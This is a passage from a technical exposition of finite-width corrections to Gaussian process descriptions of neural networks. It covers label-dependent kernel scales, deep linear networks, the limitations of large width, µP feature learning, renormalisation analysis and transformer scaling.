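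The effect on the predictions is tiny with so little data. For labels 1 and $-1$, the mean prediction at 30° falls from 0.399 by about $0.06/N$. This correction contains products of three labels, so the prediction is no longer a linear function of the labels. In 2021, Gadi Naveh and colleagues used this kind of expansion to correct the Gaussian process predictions for networks trained by noisy gradient descent.

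### A scale to be inferred from the labels

The network that draws only linear functions shows what happens with more data. Let every weight have variance 1, so that $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. As before, the $d$ slopes are independent Gaussians for fixed outgoing weights, with variance

$$\tau=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^2.$$

The network is therefore a Gaussian process with kernel $\tau K$, where the scale $\tau$ is random. At a width of 1,000, $\tau$ is typically within about 5% of 1, and the excess kurtosis of the output is 0.006.

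Now suppose the network has to fit $m$ labels without noise, where $m$ is at most $d$ and no training input is a linear combination of the others. Let

$$r=\frac{y^TK^{-1}y}{m}.$$

This ratio averages 1 for labels drawn from the Gaussian process. Doubling every label multiplies it by 4. For large $N$, and up to a constant, the posterior for the scale is

$$\ln p(\tau\,|\,y)\approx-\frac N2\,(\tau-\ln\tau)-\frac m2\left(\frac r\tau+\ln\tau\right).$$

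The first term comes from the prior and pulls $\tau$ towards 1 with a strength proportional to $N$. The second comes from the labels and pulls $\tau$ towards $r$ with a strength proportional to $m$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable value,

$$\tau^2-\Big(1-\frac mN\Big)\tau-\frac{m}{N}\,r=0.$$

| $m/N$ | Scale $\tau$ if $r=4$ | Scale $\tau$ if $r=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
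| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.27 |

With 1,000 hidden units, 1,000 examples and $r=4$, the variance of every prediction is twice what the Gaussian process gives, even though a histogram of the untrained network's output at one input would look Gaussian.

The negative log-density, $-\ln p(y)$, shows why a small correction can matter this much. At the training labels, its quadratic part is $mr/2$ and its leading quartic term is $-m^2r^2/(4N)$, which is negative because the random scale makes large outputs more likely. The quartic term is $mr/(2N)$ times the size of the quadratic one. For one output of typical size, this ratio is $1/(2N)$, which is negligible. For 1,000 labels with $r=4$ and $N=1{,}000$, the ratio is 2, so the correction is larger than the term it corrects, and stopping the expansion at the quartic term no longer works.

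A different scale does not always change the mean prediction. Without label noise, $\tau$ cancels from the regression formula, and only the variance changes. If the labels contain noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$, the mean prediction for a given $\tau$ is

$$\mu(x)=k(x)^T\Big(K+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}I\Big)^{-1}y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The network behaves like the original Gaussian process with a different noise level. And if $r=1$, the most probable scale stays at 1 for any amount of data.

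### Depth multiplies the effect of the data

In 2021, Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved deep linear networks in the limit where $m$ and $N$ grow together. Helias and colleagues explain that the predictor still uses the Gaussian process kernel, but multiplied by a scale that depends on the labels. This scale is a product of $L$ factors, one for each hidden layer. Helias and colleagues checked that the most probable solution gives every layer the same factor in a network with four hidden layers of width 100.

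Without label noise, this common factor $q$ satisfies

$$1-q=\frac mN\left(1-\frac r{q^L}\right),\qquad \tau=q^L.$$

With $r=4$ and ten times as many hidden units per layer as examples, the scale is 1.23 for one hidden layer, 2.20 for ten and 3.55 for 100. In a deep network each factor is close to 1, and the equation simplifies to

$$\ln\tau=\frac{Lm}{N}\left(\frac r\tau-1\right).$$

Depth, width and the number of examples now enter only through $Lm/N$. Boris Hanin and Alexander Zlokapa solved deep linear networks exactly and call this combination the effective depth. When the effective depth is large, $\tau$ approaches $r$, the scale that makes the labels most probable. Helias and colleagues describe the corresponding exact result, that an infinitely deep linear network has the same posterior as a shallow one whose prior was chosen to fit the data best.

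A network can therefore be close to Gaussian before training and far from the Gaussian prediction afterwards. For example, a network with ten hidden layers of width 1,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 0.06 before training, but with 1,000 training examples, $Lm/N$ is 10.

These equations replace the random scale with its most probable value. Helias and colleagues warn that the omitted fluctuations around that value can noticeably affect the predictions in some settings.

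### What happens inside the hidden layer

So far, the labels have changed only the size of the kernel that relates inputs to outputs. The same posterior also changes the hidden representations. In the linear network with one hidden layer, fitting the labels fixes one combination of the hidden units, namely the one that the outgoing weights read. The other $N-1$ independent combinations keep their prior distribution. The average kernel of the hidden layer is therefore exactly

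$$\mathbb{E}[C\,|\,y]=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)K+\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\tau\,\Big|\,y\Big]\,yy^T.$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, half labelled 1 and half $-1$, and a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Then $K$ is the identity matrix, $r=1$ and $\tau$ stays near 1. The kernel entry for two different inputs rises from 0 to about 0.001 if their labels agree and falls to about $-0.001$ if they differ. The million small changes all follow the pattern of the labels, so together they raise the kernel's eigenvalue in the direction of $y$ from 1 to 2, while the other eigenvalues hardly change.

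Helias and colleagues find the same pattern with a more general method. The entries change by order $1/N$, and one eigenvalue differs from the rest by an amount of order one when $m$ is proportional to $N$. In this linear network, the change does not affect the mean prediction. In nonlinear networks, a kernel that changes shape can also reduce the number of examples needed to learn a target.

For nonlinear networks, how the labels change the kernel depends on the approximation. One approximation treats the hidden values as jointly Gaussian, and the labels again change only the kernel's overall scale. Another lets every entry of the kernel adapt and solves for the kernel and the network's errors together, since each depends on the other. Helias and colleagues trace this second approach to work by Naveh and Ringel and by Seroussi and colleagues.

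### The case against width

If widening a network takes away its ability to adapt, a narrower one might learn better. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that finite networks have flexibility in their top-layer representation that infinitely wide networks lack. This is hard to test fairly, because a narrow network can also represent fewer functions.

In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) separated the two effects using deep Gaussian processes, the compositions described earlier. With suitable kernels, even a model with one unit per layer can approximate any continuous function, so extra width adds no new functions and changes only the prior.

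A deep Gaussian process provably becomes an ordinary one as its layers widen. The proof makes the argument about $V$ precise by showing that a model whose last layer is Gaussian for fixed hidden values is a Gaussian process only if the covariance $C$ is the same in every draw. At finite width, the posterior mean is an average of predictors with different kernels, weighted in a way that depends on the labels, but in the wide limit only one kernel remains.

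For example, take a two-layer model in which both layers have kernels of the Gauss-net shape with length 1 and variance 1, and the second layer measures distance by the mean squared difference between hidden values. For two inputs with first-layer correlation $k_1$, this difference approaches $2(1-k_1)$ as the hidden layer widens. The limiting kernel is therefore $\exp(k_1-1)$, which depends only on the distance between the inputs. This kernel treats every region alike, so it fits a sudden jump poorly. With a single hidden unit, the model can stretch the inputs apart at the jump and keep the function smooth elsewhere. Pleiss and Cunningham saw this behaviour when they fitted a noisy step function, and the fit got worse as width increased.

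Pleiss and Cunningham then tested the models on six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training examples each, sampling from the posterior directly. The deep Gaussian processes got worse almost steadily as they widened, and the best width was usually 1 or 2. Bayesian neural networks usually did best with 8 to 16 hidden units. Pleiss and Cunningham had chosen kernel settings for each dataset that suited the infinitely wide limit, so the comparison, if anything, favoured wide models. When they added depth with the prior covariance held fixed, three layers gave the best result on four of the six datasets.

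The evidence is weaker for networks trained in the usual way. Pleiss and Cunningham added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and kept its strength fixed as they varied the width. On MNIST, accuracy with stronger penalties peaked at a width of around 1,000, but with weak penalties, wider networks tended to do better. Weaker penalties there also tended to give higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers did best at widths of roughly 500 to 1,000. Pleiss and Cunningham did not tune the penalty separately for each width, so their results cannot show that a well-tuned wide network would be worse.

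Pleiss and Cunningham also point out that wide networks may be easier to optimise, which could outweigh a worse prior. This would fit Peleg and Hein's finding that the benefit of width came from SGD. Pleiss and Cunningham cite the 2020 paper's claim that networks become simpler near the infinite-width limit, and their own theorem is consistent with it. However, they disagree with that paper about whether the simpler distribution is an advantage.

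### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Feature learning is lost because the output is multiplied by $1/\sqrt N$ and the learning rate does not grow with $N$. Several groups found in 2018 that one-hidden-layer networks behave differently with a factor of $1/N$. Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and Greg Yang and Edward Hu in 2021 extended the idea to deep networks.

The difference follows from counting powers of $N$. If the output is scaled by $1/\sqrt N$, the gradient for one hidden weight is of order $1/\sqrt N$, and so is the change in that weight. The $N$ units together change the output by $N\times\frac1{\sqrt N}\times\frac1{\sqrt N}$, which is of order one. If the output is scaled by $1/N$, the gradient is of order $1/N$, but with a learning rate proportional to $N$, each weight changes by an amount of order one.

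| | Factor $1/\sqrt N$, constant learning rate | Factor $1/N$, learning rate proportional to $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Change in one hidden weight | order $1/\sqrt N$ | order 1 |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |

For the straight-line network, the growth of the weights can be calculated exactly. Suppose it has one input number and trains on a single example, $x=1$ with label 1. Let $A$ be the mean square of all its weights and $\bar s$ the average of the products $a_iw_i$. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps $A^2-\bar s^2$ constant. In a wide network with the factor $1/N$, $A$ starts near 1 and $\bar s$ rises from about 0 to 1, so $A$ grows to about $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, even at infinite width. With the factor $1/\sqrt N$ and an initial output of zero, $\bar s$ rises only to $1/\sqrt N$. At a width of 10,000, $A$ then grows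 from 1 to 1.00005.

Halverson derives the general rule for deep networks. The output needs an extra factor of exactly $1/\sqrt N$, relative to the standard scaling, for both the hidden values and the predictions to change at a finite rate. Any weaker reduction gives no feature learning in the limit. Rescaling the weights can move powers of $N$ between the weights and the learning rate, but only one choice, the maximal update parameterisation (µP), makes the learning rate independent of width. According to Simon and colleagues, Yang and Hu showed that every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial falls into one of two classes, one where the features stay frozen and one where they evolve.

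Output scale can have the same effect in a network of fixed width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 ReLU units is trained to imitate a network with three. With a small output multiplier, the hidden weights grow and align with the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly change.

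Bayesian conditioning on noiseless labels also produces feature learning under the $1/N$ factor. Dividing the output by an extra $\sqrt N$ divides the prior variance by $N$, so labels of a fixed size become less likely under the prior as the network widens. In the linear example, this multiplies $r$ by $N$, and the labels then influence the scale as strongly as the prior does, even with $m$ fixed. The equation for $\tau$ becomes $\tau^2-\tau-mr=0$, with $r$ computed from the original kernel. For the single example above, $\tau$ is 1.62 at infinite width.

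The 2020 claim remains true of the untrained network, because rescaling the output does not change its excess kurtosis. But the claim is much less informative about learning, because no regression with a fixed kernel describes how the infinitely wide network trains. The trained output is an average over many units, so networks with different random seeds approach the same function as width grows. In the limit, the distribution over trained functions is as simple as possible, since it is concentrated on a single function, but that function depends on features learned from the labels.

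### Which corrections survive with more data

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) studies how the effect of departures from the Gaussian process changes as the dataset grows. Its method removes the kernel eigenfunctions with the smallest eigenvalues, which cannot be learned from the data, and rescales the rest, whereas the earlier renormalisation analysis by Halverson and colleagues varied the range of inputs.

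Suppose the $k$-th eigenvalue falls as $k^{-1-\alpha}$, a pattern common in real datasets. Training examples can teach an eigenfunction once $m$ times its eigenvalue exceeds the noise variance $\varepsilon^2$, so the number of learnable eigenfunctions is about

$$k_m=\Big(\frac m{\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha=1$, a hundred times as much data makes ten times as many eigenfunctions learnable.

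Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a weak quartic term, which can represent finite width or a change in the loss function. Let $E$ be the mean squared difference between the network and the target. The usual data term in the log-density is $mE/(2\varepsilon^2)$, and the quartic term has size $mUE^2$, where $U$ is its coupling. The ratio of the quartic term to the data term is $2\varepsilon^2UE$, so for a fixed $U$ the quartic term matters less as the error falls. With enough data, the models they study approach a Gaussian process again, and the theory gives the leading corrections to the Gaussian process's learning curve.

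If the target's squared coefficients fall as $k^{-1-\beta}$ with $\beta>0$, the part the network has not yet learned shrinks as $k_m^{-\beta}$. If $\beta<0$, the target has so much weight on the minor eigenfunctions that the sum of the squared coefficients diverges. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find that the Gaussian fixed point is unstable in this case.

This is consistent with the linear example, even though more data moved the scale further from its Gaussian value there. The scale affects the mean prediction only through the noise level $\varepsilon^2/\tau$, which matters less once the data dominate the noise. The renormalisation theory also assumes that the non-Gaussian terms are weak, so it does not cover networks whose features change substantially.

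### Transformers at practical scale

Large language models are far from the limit in which width grows and the dataset stays fixed. Simon and colleagues note that practical widths $N$ are much smaller than the number of training examples $m$. Compute-optimal training, which minimises loss for a given amount of computation, increases the data in proportion to the number of parameters. At fixed depth, a transformer's parameter count grows roughly as $N^2$, so $m/N$ grows roughly in proportion to $N$. Widening a model this way takes it further from the fixed-data limit, although words in a text are not independent examples and $m$ is only a rough count.

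Many theorists still hope that an infinite network of the right kind describes large models. Simon and colleagues call this the discretisation hypothesis and list it as an open question. Under this hypothesis, a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a grid approximates a continuous fluid, so a finite network usually saves computation but performs worse. Finding a benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis. Pleiss and Cunningham's results don't refute it, because they compare finite networks with a limit whose features are frozen, and µP gives another limit in which features are learned.

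The best evidence from transformers concerns learning rates. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate fell as the models widened. With µP it stayed nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same learning rate for a large one. This suggests that some aspects of training stabilise at practical widths, as the feature-learning limit predicts. However, the theory describes only the limit and does not fully explain why the learning rate transfers so well at the widths people use. The experiment also did not test whether the models' outputs are close to Gaussian.

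Dividing each residual layer's contribution by the depth $L$ or by $\sqrt L$ gives two different infinite-depth limits, and transformers trained under the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit is more relevant.

A fixed kernel may still describe fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model stays close to its linear approximation. The relevant kernel is then the tangent kernel of the pretrained model, which already contains the features learned in pretraining, rather than the kernel of a random network.
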